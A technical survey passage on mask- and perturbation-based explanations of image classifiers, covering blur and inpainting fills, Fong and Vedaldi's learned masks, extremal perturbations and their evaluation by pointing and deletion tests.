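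Later work suggests that the edits themselves can change a network's prediction. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted randomly chosen pixels, blurred them or filled them with a mean colour. They show examples where each edit changes the prediction although most of the content is still visible. Scattered pixels are probably the worst case. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) finds that filling with zeros creates few artificial edges when the removed region is compact, as with Grad-CAM, and far more when it consists of isolated pixels. Smooth masks should create fewer of these edges, though the outline of a compact patch can still be one.

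### What blur and flat colour leave behind

A replacement can fail by leaving evidence in place or by adding something that disturbs the classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird automatically and replaced everything inside the outline. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, classified 92.3 per cent of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4 per cent when the bird was blurred, 13.3 per cent when it was replaced with grey, 8.9 per cent when a generative network filled the outline with plausible background, and 4.4 per cent when it was replaced with noise. A blurred or grey bird keeps its silhouette, which may be enough to identify some species. But the replacement that lowers accuracy most isn't necessarily the best, because noise can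 also lower accuracy by disrupting how the classifier processes the rest of the picture.

Blur can be too weak even when it covers the whole image. Across 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 network had classified correctly, the average class score after full blurring was 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. If a fully blurred image still scores 0.6, a circular starting mask that passes the 99 per cent test may leave the classifier fairly confident.

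Flat colour has the opposite problem. The classifier gave one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs a probability of 0.832 for freight car. Greying out part of the car lowered this to 0.391, but greying out patches of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. They also examined 100,000 images that LIME had made by greying out parts of 200 photographs, and found that the classifier put about a fifth of them into just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom named hen-of-the-woods. The grey patches were evidently acting as evidence for other classes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares eleven kinds of replacement content and reports that a ResNet classifier gives some common ones a high score for a particular class when they are the whole input.

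### Filling the region with a generative model

Chang and colleagues change the question. Instead of asking how the score responds to blur, they ask what the classifier would answer if it had not received the region at all. In terms of probabilities, this is

P(c | rest of image) = average over plausible fills of P(c | rest of image, fill)

If the hidden region is a dog's head, and three equally likely ways of completing the picture give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the answer is their average, 0.6. A photograph has too many plausible completions to list, so Chang and colleagues sample them from an inpainting network, which learns to fill holes in images from their surroundings. They mainly use the Contextual Attention network (CA).

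An inpainting network needs each pixel marked as either missing or present, so it can't handle half-deleted pixels. FIDO therefore learns, for each part of the image, the probability of keeping it. At each step it draws a batch of on-off masks from these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, using a continuous approximation to the on-off choice. The score is the log-odds, log P − log(1 − P), whose slope does not vanish when the classifier is confident. A search takes 300 batches, about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

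One experiment ran the same search with six fills on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and used two measures to compare them. The saliency metric crops the image to the smallest box that contains the marked pixels, enlarges the crop and computes log(area share) − log(class probability), counting any area share below 0.05 as 0.05. Lower values are better, and small boxes in which the classifier still recognises the object get low values. The box error is the share of images in which this box fails to match one that a person drew around the object.

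| Fill used in the search | Saliency metric | Box error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colour | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder (a generative network) | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA | −0.021 | 57.0% |

CA is best on the saliency metric and worst on box error. Chang and colleagues argue that a compact region sufficient for the classifier need not match the box a person would draw. This is fair, since box error measures agreement with people. The saliency metric also has a weakness, because an enlarged crop is itself an unusual input. Filling in with a plain average of nearby pixels gives a good part of the improvement without a generative network.

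Changing the fill while keeping the old search helps much less. Chang and colleagues used the CA inpainter in Fong and Vedaldi's search, cutting the continuous mask at a threshold. On 1,000 images, the saliency metric (lower is better) ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold, compared with 1.097 for the original method with blur and −0.092 for FIDO with CA. Agarwal and Nguyen also report that an inpainter did not make the original search more accurate, though they do not show the data. They suspect that the area and smoothness penalties shape the mask so strongly that the fill hardly matters.

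Agarwal and Nguyen also reject the preservation game for this purpose. It keeps the object and requires the inpainter to generate everything around it, which the inpainter was not trained to do. In their tests on bird photographs, the generated backgrounds contained pieces of feather and beak. The deletion game only requires the inpainter to replace the object with background. The two groups disagree about which game is better because Chang and colleagues consider how easily the classifier goes wrong, while Agarwal and Nguyen consider how easily the inpainter does.

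A variant of the method starts from the intact image and deletes the two mask cells with the largest gradients at each step until the class score reaches chance level. It has no area penalty, smoothness penalty or jitter. The box error on ImageNet fell from 29.35 per cent with the original method to 24.4 per cent with the new search and blur, and to 24.03 per cent with the new search and inpainting, so almost all of the gain came from the search. The deletion score fell from 0.165 to 0.153 and then to 0.131 across the same three versions, so inpainting contributed more than half of that improvement. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, so the inpainted version did not benefit from a matching fill.

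Newer inpainters produce more convincing pictures. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, used an inpainter named LaMa in LIME and compared the altered images with real ones by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. LaMa scored 6.7, LIME's usual flat colour scored 30.5, and DeepFill, the inpainter from Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments, scored 56.5. By this measure, DeepFill's images were further from real photographs than images filled with flat colour, so an inpainter is not always more natural than a simple fill.

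With masks expanded by 3 pixels, LaMa improved the average saliency metric on 100 images from −1.625 for plain LIME to −1.816. (Lindl and colleagues take the best of 20 thresholds for each image, so these values are not comparable with FIDO's.) Repeated runs agreed slightly less with LaMa (0.85) than with plain LIME (0.89), where 1 is perfect agreement, and less still with DeepFill (0.72). Lindl and colleagues suggest this is because an inpainted patch changes with whatever else is hidden, while a flat patch looks the same in every sample. Agarwal and Nguyen had found that inpainting made LIME more consistent, but they used a different classifier and different measures of similarity. Lindl and colleagues' method takes about 12 seconds per image, compared with 4 for LIME.

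### The assumptions an infilling model adds

Chang and colleagues accept that their explanations can only be as good as the generative model. Even a very good inpainter may cause problems by putting the deleted object back. Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, and LaMa reconstructed them from slivers of red that the mask had missed at the edges. Expanding the mask to cover the slivers made LaMa fill the area with background instead. In a similar case in *Back to the Baseline*, two attribution methods removed different pixels, but a diffusion model, a type of image generator, restored the same content each time, and both methods got the same deletion score. The paper concludes that the inpainter's effect is hard to separate from the classifier's.

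Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. If a dog's body implies its head, a fill that restores the head correctly shows what the rest of the image implies. But the inpainter makes that inference, and the classifier might fail to recognise a headless dog. The search would not reveal this, because the inpainter always restores the head. Petsiuk and colleagues' example of a car recognised by its road has the same problem. An inpainter that has learned that cars stand on roads will replace the deleted road with another, so the score will not drop and the classifier's dependence on roads will stay hidden. A flat grey fill would expose that dependence, but it would make the picture unnatural.

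Cohen and colleagues make the generator's contribution explicit when they use infilling to evaluate attribution maps. They prompt Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to fill the most important region with the classifier's second choice of class. A map does well if the prediction changes to that class. The fill adds evidence for the second class, so the test measures both whether the region supported the original class and whether it can support another. This test separated real attribution maps from random ones more clearly than blur did on three convolutional networks (0.55 against 0.42 on VGG, for example), but it had no advantage on a vision transformer, scoring 0.57 against blur's 0.59. It works only for classes that the generator can draw recognisably, which left 661 of 1,000 for two of the networks.

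Another approach keeps the crude fill but corrects the classifier's response to it. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a brain scan whose label changes from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant patches are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. They fit a linear correction to the raw class scores so that predictions for masked images agree better with those for the intact ones. The correction needs no generative model or retraining, and it reduced the overall drift towards particular classes, often by more than retraining did. Filling with a mean colour gave inconsistent results. LIME and another perturbation method also produced better rankings on the corrected classifier for brain scans, but Sridhar and colleagues did not test learned masks. The correction can remove a general bias towards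 "healthy", but because it acts only on the final scores, it cannot distinguish a score drop caused by a swirl on the rim of a cup from one caused by removing the cup.

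## What the masks showed about image classifiers

In addition to running the transfer test, Fong and Vedaldi used learned masks in 2017 to study what GoogLeNet relies on and to compare their method with others. The results are for one convolutional network of that period, trained on ImageNet.

### How small a region is enough

If a mask marks the smallest region that matters, blurring a small box around that region should suppress the class score. To test this, Fong and Vedaldi scaled each attribution map to run from 0 to 1, applied eleven evenly spaced thresholds, and drew the tightest box around what remained at each threshold. They blurred each box, ran GoogLeNet again, and looked for the smallest box that achieved a given amount of suppression.

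As in the transfer test, they measured suppression relative to the effect of blurring the whole image. If a photograph scores 0.90 intact and 0.10 when fully blurred, 80 per cent suppression requires a score of 0.26 or lower, and 99 per cent requires about 0.11 or lower. (The formula in the paper runs from 0 to −1 instead of from 1 to 0, which is probably a misprint.) On average, learned masks gave the smallest boxes at all four suppression levels tested (80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent).

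The test favors learned masks in two ways. First, it uses the same blur and classifier that the search used to find the region. *Back to the Baseline* argues that the ranking of attribution methods by insertion and deletion scores is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement, so a replacement other than blur might have changed the order. Second, the box has to enclose every point above the threshold, so a single stray spot in a corner makes it large. The smoothness penalty discourages such spots in a learned mask, while gradient maps are full of them. The result is good evidence that the search finds compact regions that have a large effect when blurred, but weaker evidence that the other maps misrepresent the classifier.

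### The truck bumper and the chocolate sauce

The maps most similar to the learned masks came from contrastive excitation backprop. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method, which passes a signal from the class output back through the network. Each unit divides the signal it receives among the units that feed it through positive weights, in proportion to their activation times the weight. The contrastive version then subtracts the map for "not this class". In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the plain "elephant" map also covers the zebra, and the subtraction makes the elephant stand out.

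For one photograph of a truck, the contrastive method highlighted the back bumper, while the learned mask covered the upper half of the vehicle. Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box chosen from each map. Blurring the box from the learned mask strongly suppressed the truck score, but blurring the bumper raised it from 0.717 to 0.850. Treated as a prediction about deletion, the contrastive map was wrong here. The score may have risen because the bumper counted against "truck", or because blurring removed evidence for a competing class.

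Another photograph, labelled "chocolate sauce", shows a jar of sauce and a spoon. The mask marked the spoon, which surprised Fong and Vedaldi, so they blurred each object separately and found that the spoon mattered more. They suggest that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at, though they give no count. The blurring test is good evidence that GoogLeNet relied on the area around the spoon in this photograph. Their explanation of why it did so is still a guess, which one could test by counting spoons in the training images or by showing the network sauce without a spoon.

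Masks can also make a classifier look better than its accuracy suggests. GoogLeNet correctly labelled only 4 of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of sunglasses, yet the "sunglasses" masks marked the glasses in most of the 50. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the network had learned reasonably well what sunglasses look like. When they minimised the scores of the top five classes instead, the masks marked what had led the network to other labels. Their conclusion is less secure for the 13 photographs where "sunglasses" scored below 0.005 before any blurring, because the search had almost no score to reduce.

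### Eyes and feet

While looking through masks for animal images, Fong and Vedaldi noticed that faces seemed to matter more than feet. They checked this on 3,558 ImageNet photographs from 76 animal classes, using existing annotations of where the eyes and feet were. At each annotated point, they averaged the mask values in a 5 by 5 window. In these deletion masks, 1 means kept, so a lower value means the search deleted more at that point.

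In all 76 classes, the average value was lower at the eyes than at the feet. The ratio of feet to eyes was 3.82 for tigers (25 images) but only 1.07 for bison (22 images), where the two were almost equal. A ratio near 3.8 would result, for example, from mask values of 0.76 at the feet and 0.20 at the eyes. Fong and Vedaldi also give averages by type of animal:

| Group | Classes | Feet-to-eyes ratio |
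|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

The direction is consistent, but the experiment does not show whether the eyes themselves matter. The masks are coarse and smooth, so a low value at an eye may come from the muzzle or the ears. Position could also contribute, because the search starts from a circle in the middle of the picture and feet are often near the bottom edge. Blurring eyes and feet directly, in patches of equal size, would have tested the claim without relying on the masks.

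### Masks for adversarial images

Fong and Vedaldi also tried masks on adversarial images, using one attack at one strength. They call it a "one-step iterative method" and cite Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, who describe no attack by that name. Their "fast" method takes a single step,

X + ε·sign(∇J)

where J is the classifier's loss for the correct class and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the image. Every colour value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Their two iterative methods take many small steps and keep each value within ε of the original. Whichever version Fong and Vedaldi used, ε was 8, so no colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

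The masks for adversarial images looked visibly abnormal. Fong and Vedaldi trained an AlexNet network to distinguish clean from adversarial images using only the attribution map for the top predicted class, with 4,000 examples for training and 1,000 for validation. It was right 93.6 per cent of the time with learned masks, and much less often with maps from other methods. They describe only one attack, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle a different one, or an attacker who knew about it. Later, *ML-LOO* (2019) used attribution maps to detect adversarial images from several popular attacks, though on the small images of the MNIST and CIFAR datasets.

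In a second test, the researchers applied each mask to the adversarial image it was learned from, to see whether suppressing the wrong label would bring back the right one. Across 5,000 images, the label GoogLeNet had given the clean image returned to first place in 40.64 per cent of cases, and the true label ranked first in 37.32 per cent. The clean image's label was always in the top five.

The top-five figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Fong and Vedaldi do not report how often the label was already in the top five before masking. Kurakin and colleagues found that the fast method reduced the top-five accuracy of another network, Inception v3, by only about 40 per cent at low strengths. Blur also removes fine patterns wherever it is applied, so only a comparison with blurring patches of the same size elsewhere would show how much the mask's position contributed.

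### Drawing boxes and pointing at objects

Researchers often evaluate attribution maps by checking whether they agree with a person's annotation of the object. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their method to do well on such tests, but ran two for completeness.

The localisation test measures box error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A box counts as an error if its overlap with the annotated box, divided by the total area the two cover, is below 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks that minimised the scores of the top five classes together, to cover more of the object. These masks had error rates of 43.1 to 44.0 per cent under three ways of choosing the box. They had the lowest rate of the methods tested under one of these, but plain excitation backprop had a rate of 38.7 per cent under another. The usual masks, learned for a single class, had error rates of 46.0 to 48.4 per cent. Using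 five classes brings the boxes closer to the annotations, but the masks no longer explain the score of one class.

The other test is the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues devised to measure how well a map picks out one kind of object in a crowded scene. The experimenter chooses a class present in the image and finds the highest point of the map for that class. The point is a hit if it lies on, or within 15 pixels of, an annotated object of the class. Accuracy is the share of hits for each class, averaged over all classes. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5 per cent on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs but only 27.7 per cent on COCO, whose scenes are more cluttered.

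Fong and Vedaldi used 20,721 COCO images, about half of the validation set. The "difficult" images in the table contain at least two object classes, and the target class covers less than a quarter of the picture.

| Method | All images (%) | Difficult images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.93 | 17.86 |
| Gradient | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Learned mask | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 30.59 |
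| Excitation backprop | 41.78 | 32.73 |
| Smallest strong blur circle | 42.31 | 33.87 |
| Occlusion with squares | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Occlusion with blurred circles | 45.41 | 37.45 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 50.95 | 41.99 |

Learned masks barely beat the gradient, and Fong and colleagues later acknowledged that the method was not competitive on this benchmark. Fong and Vedaldi offer two explanations. First, the deletion game is designed to find the smallest decisive evidence, which may be a part of the object or something that merely tends to appear with it. Second, as mentioned above, the method has trouble with very small objects, which they blame on the area and smoothness penalties.

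The first explanation fits the results of the localisation test better than those of the pointing game. A mask that covers only a dog's face gives too small a box, but its strongest point is still on the dog and counts as a hit. Only evidence outside the object, such as the spoon, would cause a miss. The second explanation has some experimental support. In the distribution that Fong and Vedaldi fitted to COCO objects, the median area is about 1,800 pixels after the images are resized to 224 by 224, which is less than 4 per cent of the picture, or about 28 mask cells.

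They also tried a method without a search. They blurred the image with 784 random circles, kept the 10 per cent that lowered the classifier's score most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest of these. This scored 42.31 per cent, so they argue that looking for a small region with a strong effect is a sound principle, even though their implementation has difficulties. The comparison somewhat favours the circles, because the researchers drew their sizes and positions from statistics of annotated COCO objects, which the mask search did not have.

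### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

The two tests measure different kinds of agreement with the annotations, and they can rank the same method differently. Contrastive excitation backprop was the best method at pointing, but its localisation error rate of 57.0 per cent was among the worst. Zhang and colleagues explain that it highlights the most distinctive part of an object, while the localisation test favours maps that cover the whole object.

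Neither test measures faithfulness, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as reporting what the model does rather than what a person would do with the same input. Zhang and colleagues show a case similar to the car recognised by its road, where the map for "sink" points at the tap. They attribute this to the network, since taps and sinks often appear together. The pointing game counts this as a miss even if the map is faithful. Conversely, Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that a program that just traces edges would score well. Its output would nevertheless be the same for every classifier.

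Wang and Wang built a case in which the correct attribution is known. They trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits, where each pixel's contribution to a raw class score is exactly its value times its weight. The largest contribution always fell inside the box around the digit, so the pointing score was 100 per cent. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent because all the raw scores rose equally, but the pointing score dropped to zero. The attribution was exact both times, but only for the raw scores. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so marking that pixel would not help a deletion mask that targets a probability.

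Pointing results may still be worth reporting. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that misses may be the most informative cases, since they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. But it adds that if existing methods score highly, the classifier must rely significantly on the objects themselves, and a useful method should then score about as well. By this argument, the masks' score of 37.49 per cent against 50.95 is a reason to doubt them, and the trouble with small objects suggests that the doubt is partly justified. Editing the image is necessary to tell whether a particular miss is due to the method or the classifier, as with the spoon and the jar.

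A mask that produces a high class score may not show the evidence the network used on the intact image. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised masks directly for the insertion score, with no constraint on what happened inside the network. They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the prediction for the intact image. If the masks had revealed the evidence behind that prediction, the insertion score should have fallen sharply, but about 80 per cent of it remained. The network was evidently using other channels to reach the right answer on the masked images. The figure does not carry over to the 2017 masks, which have a smoothness penalty and mostly delete evidence instead of revealing it. The same check would still be worth running on them, because the class score is also the only network output their search uses.

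## Fixing the size of the mask in advance

Fong and colleagues object that the score, area and smoothness terms of the 2017 objective are "not commensurate". For example, an area weight that works when the score is a probability, which cannot exceed 1, would do little to limit the mask's area when the score is a raw value of 20.

A weighted penalty can also skip some mask sizes. Suppose a fully blurred image scores 0, and the best masks that keep one, two and three parts of the image score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. In the preservation game, the best choice is to keep all three parts if the penalty per part is below 0.3, and none if it is above 0.3. No weight makes the search select the single most important part. Fong and colleagues therefore fix the area beforehand, so that the search only maximises the score.

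### The smallest sufficient area

An extremal perturbation m_a is the mask that gives the highest class score f_c(Φ(x₀; m)) among all smooth masks that keep a share a of the image. As before, the mask is 1 where the image is kept and blur replaces the rest, but the class score here is the score before softmax.

To pick one mask from the series, Fong and colleagues choose a minimum score f₀ and take the smallest area that reaches it:

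a* = min { a : f_c(Φ(x₀; m_a)) ≥ f₀ }

They set f₀ to the score of the intact image. If that score is 14, and the best masks of 5, 10 and 20 per cent score 9, 12 and 15, the smallest sufficient area among the three is 20 per cent.

Part of an image can score as high for a class as the whole image, because blurring the rest may also remove evidence against that class. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. Blurring about 20 per cent lowered the score roughly as far as blurring everything. However, a mask that restores the original raw score does not necessarily restore the original label, because another class's raw score may have risen above it.

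### Sorting the mask values

To hold the mask to its target area in a differentiable way, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a template of zeros followed by ones. Fixing only the sum of the values is not enough, because a ten-pixel mask with every value at 0.3 has the right total for a target of 30 per cent but selects nothing. Counting the values close to 1 would require another setting to define "close".

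A ten-pixel mask might have the values 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. For a target of 30 per cent, the template has seven zeros and three ones.

| Sorted mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

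The area loss is the sum of the bottom row, 0.36. The mask with 0.3 everywhere has the same total mask value but a loss of 2.10. Any mask with exactly three ones and seven zeros has a loss of 0, wherever the ones are, so the loss controls the size of the region while the class score determines its position.

The gradient of this loss pushes the three highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0. If the class score's gradient is strong enough to raise the pixel at 0.3 above the one at 0.6, it replaces that pixel in the top three, and the loss starts pushing the new one towards 1 and the old one towards 0.

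The search maximises the class score minus λ times the area loss. This reintroduces a weight, λ, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as the computation allows, so that the mask's area matches the target almost exactly. They expect the precise value of λ to have little effect on which region the search selects. They run 1,600 iterations of gradient descent, starting with every mask value at 1. The weight starts at 300 and doubles a third and two thirds of the way through, ending at 1,200.

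### Smooth masks with values near 0 and 1

The mask also has to be smooth so that the search cannot exploit fine artefacts. Ordinary smoothing conflicts with the template because averaging lowers peaks. If a row of cells has the values 0, 1, 0, averaging with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 leaves only 0.5 in the middle. Fong and colleagues replace the average with a maximum:

m(u) = maxᵥ k(u − v)·m̄(v)

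Here m̄ is the coarse mask that the search adjusts, and k is a kernel that equals 1 at its centre and falls with distance. (The published formula for k omits a minus sign, so as printed k grows with distance.) If k is 0.5 for adjacent cells, the row becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5. A cell with the value 1 keeps it, because the maximum includes the cell's own value times 1. The result also cannot change faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does. The kernel therefore guarantees a minimum smoothness, whereas the 2017 penalty only discourages roughness.

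A plain maximum depends on one cell at a time, so the other cells receive no gradient. The smooth maximum is a weighted average of the values fᵢ, with weights proportional to exp(fᵢ/T). For the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the published setting of 1/T ≈ 20 gives weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, for a result of 0.89. A very large T gives the ordinary average, 0.6, and a T near zero gives the maximum, 0.9. The edge of a region still needs intermediate values, which add to the area loss, so the search slightly favors regions with short outlines.

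Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* stores a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image. It interpolates between them to blur each pixel by a different amount. Interpolating also avoids the zero derivative that the 2017 formula has at the intact image, so the search can start there.

### Preserving and deleting with one mask

Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid objective, taken from Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal, who trained a second network to predict masks in 2017. It maximises

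f_c(Φ(x₀; m)) − f_c(Φ(x₀; 1 − m))

so the score should be high when only the region is visible and low when only the region is blurred.

The hybrid objective helps when the fixed area is too small for the deletion or preservation game to work alone. In the photograph of two dogs, the score is 0.90 if either dog is visible and 0.05 if neither is. A deletion mask with room for only one dog leaves the score at 0.90 wherever it goes, so the search has no basis for choosing a position. The hybrid objective is higher for a mask on one dog (0.90 − 0.90 = 0) than for a mask on the background (0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85). If the mask has room for both dogs, the objective can reach 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The preservation game fails when the classifier needs both the violin and the bow but the mask has room for only one, because the score stays low wherever the mask goes. The hybrid objective is again 0 for a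 mask on either object and −0.85 for a mask on the background.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines a related concept, the complete explanation, as a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the classification, with no smaller part that is both. In the example, the complete explanation consists of both dogs. Fong and colleagues used the hybrid objective to check whether masks change when the network's weights are randomised, but most of their experiments used preservation.

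### What the masks showed

Most of the experiments used VGG16 and mask areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image. Searching for a mask at all six areas takes 9,600 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 300 for the 2017 method. The user still has to choose the areas, the threshold, the kernel width and the maximum blur, although Fong and colleagues write that their method removes all tunable hyperparameters from the optimisation.

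The smallest masks often marked a distinctive part, such as the fretboard of a banjo or an elephant's tusk, and larger ones covered more of the object. Each mask comes from a separate search, so a larger mask need not contain a smaller one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) instead learns a ranking of the pixels, so the top 10 per cent always contains the top 5 per cent. It learns the ranking using a differentiable version of the deletion and insertion scores.

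Fong and colleagues also tested whether larger masks give higher scores. For 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew, which they take as a sign that the network usually accumulates evidence monotonically. But the test covers only areas below a*. If it used the six standard areas, an image with a* at 20 per cent contributed a single comparison, between 5 and 10 per cent, and an image with a* at 10 per cent contributed none. Above a*, the score must fall at some point whenever part of an image outscores the whole, as with the porcupine, because it has to return to the full image's score as the mask grows to cover everything.

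The pointing game gave the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | PASCAL, VGG16 | PASCAL, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

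Extremal perturbations led in one of the four columns. On COCO with VGG16 they scored 51.5 per cent, well above the 37.49 per cent of the 2017 masks, but the earlier figure comes from GoogLeNet and about half the images. Grad-CAM also scored 13 points higher in this test than in the 2017 one, while the gradient's score barely changed, so part of the masks' gain may come from the change of network. A nearly binary mask has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum to find one. They used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller.

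The same area loss also works on channels inside a network. Fong and colleagues learned a mask with one value for each of the 528 channels in one GoogLeNet layer, to find which channels are enough to keep a class score. In one example, 25 channels were enough. Averaging such masks over all images of a class picked out channels that seemed specific to that class.

### Could a smaller mask reach the threshold?

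Fong and colleagues argue that an extremal mask describes a family of edits, because no smaller mask reaches the same score. Their claim follows from the definition if m_a is the best mask for every area, but the search does not establish that it is.

Running the classifier on the masked image can confirm that a mask succeeds, but a failure at 10 per cent shows only that the search did not find a good enough mask of that size. Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, and a large λ makes it harder for a low-ranked pixel to rise past the others. The search also tries only preset areas, so if it fails at 10 per cent and succeeds at 20, a mask of 11 per cent might also succeed. The reported a* is therefore an upper bound on the smallest sufficient area. Even with a perfect search, the result would apply only to smooth masks and this kind of blur.

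Solving the problem exactly is impractical for real images. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, note that finding a minimal sufficient set of pixels is DP-complete, so no efficient general solution is known. They approximate such a set with ReX, a tool that needs no gradients. ReX masks combinations of image regions, divides the useful regions further, and ranks pixels by their estimated responsibility for the label. It then restores pixels in that order until the original label returns.

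Across 15 classifiers, the average set covered from 5 per cent of the image for a ConvNeXt-V2 network to 25 per cent for an Inception-ResNet. In every network, misclassified images needed larger sets on average. These areas are not comparable with a*, because ReX only has to restore the label, sometimes with very low confidence. The differences between networks may partly reflect how well each one handles a blank background.

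A weaker claim is that no part of the region would suffice by itself. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses this definition for sets of superpixels that keep at least 90 per cent of the original score when blur replaces the rest. A different, smaller set could still reach that threshold, and a single image often has several sets that fit the definition. *DD-CAM* (2026) looks for minimal sufficient sets by delta debugging, a software-testing technique that removes groups of elements and checks whether the result stays the same. It removes feature maps or, in a vision transformer, the patch representations that enter the final block. Each of these representations already contains information from other patches, so a small set of them is not the same as a small part of the photograph.

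### Masks on newer image networks

Researchers still disagree about how freely a mask's shape should vary. In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) argue that masks with a separate value for each cell are often fragmented and can exploit artefacts, and that smoothing them reduces fidelity. They instead learn a single closed outline, described by a few wave coefficients, around a movable centre.

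They compared these outlines with the 2019 smooth masks on 100 ImageNet photographs. For a ResNet-50, the smooth masks placed 80.6 per cent of their attribution inside the annotated object, against 77.9 per cent for the outlines. For DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, the outlines placed more inside the object, 81.4 per cent against 75.8. Both methods had faithfulness correlations close to zero, from −0.052 to 0.091. The outlines give tidier regions, but these results give little reason to trust one method over the other as an account of the network. A single outline also fits elongated objects poorly.

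Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, constrain the mask less. Their method, SEAMS, learns a mask value for every pixel while keeping the network's output close to its original value. It replaces the parts of the image that the mask leaves out with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The mask's area can vary again, with a fixed penalty weight of 2.

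They also reran extremal perturbations on recent architectures. The table shows three tests on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The first fills removed pixels with a flat colour, and the other two estimate them from neighbouring pixels. iGOS++ also optimises masks. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and LeGrad is a gradient-based method for transformers.

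| Method | Least important pixels removed first (higher is better) | Only the top 10% kept (higher is better) | Most important pixels removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0 | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 44.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

Extremal perturbations did poorly in the middle column, but that test penalises compact regions. On a smaller transformer, keeping a random scatter of 10 per cent of the pixels gave a class probability of 51.6 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for a central box of the same size. Scattered pixels let the fill reconstruct much of the photograph. SEAMS scored 58.8 per cent on that network, only 7 points more than the random scatter. The low score of extremal perturbations may therefore be due as much to the shape of their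 masks as to the regions they select.

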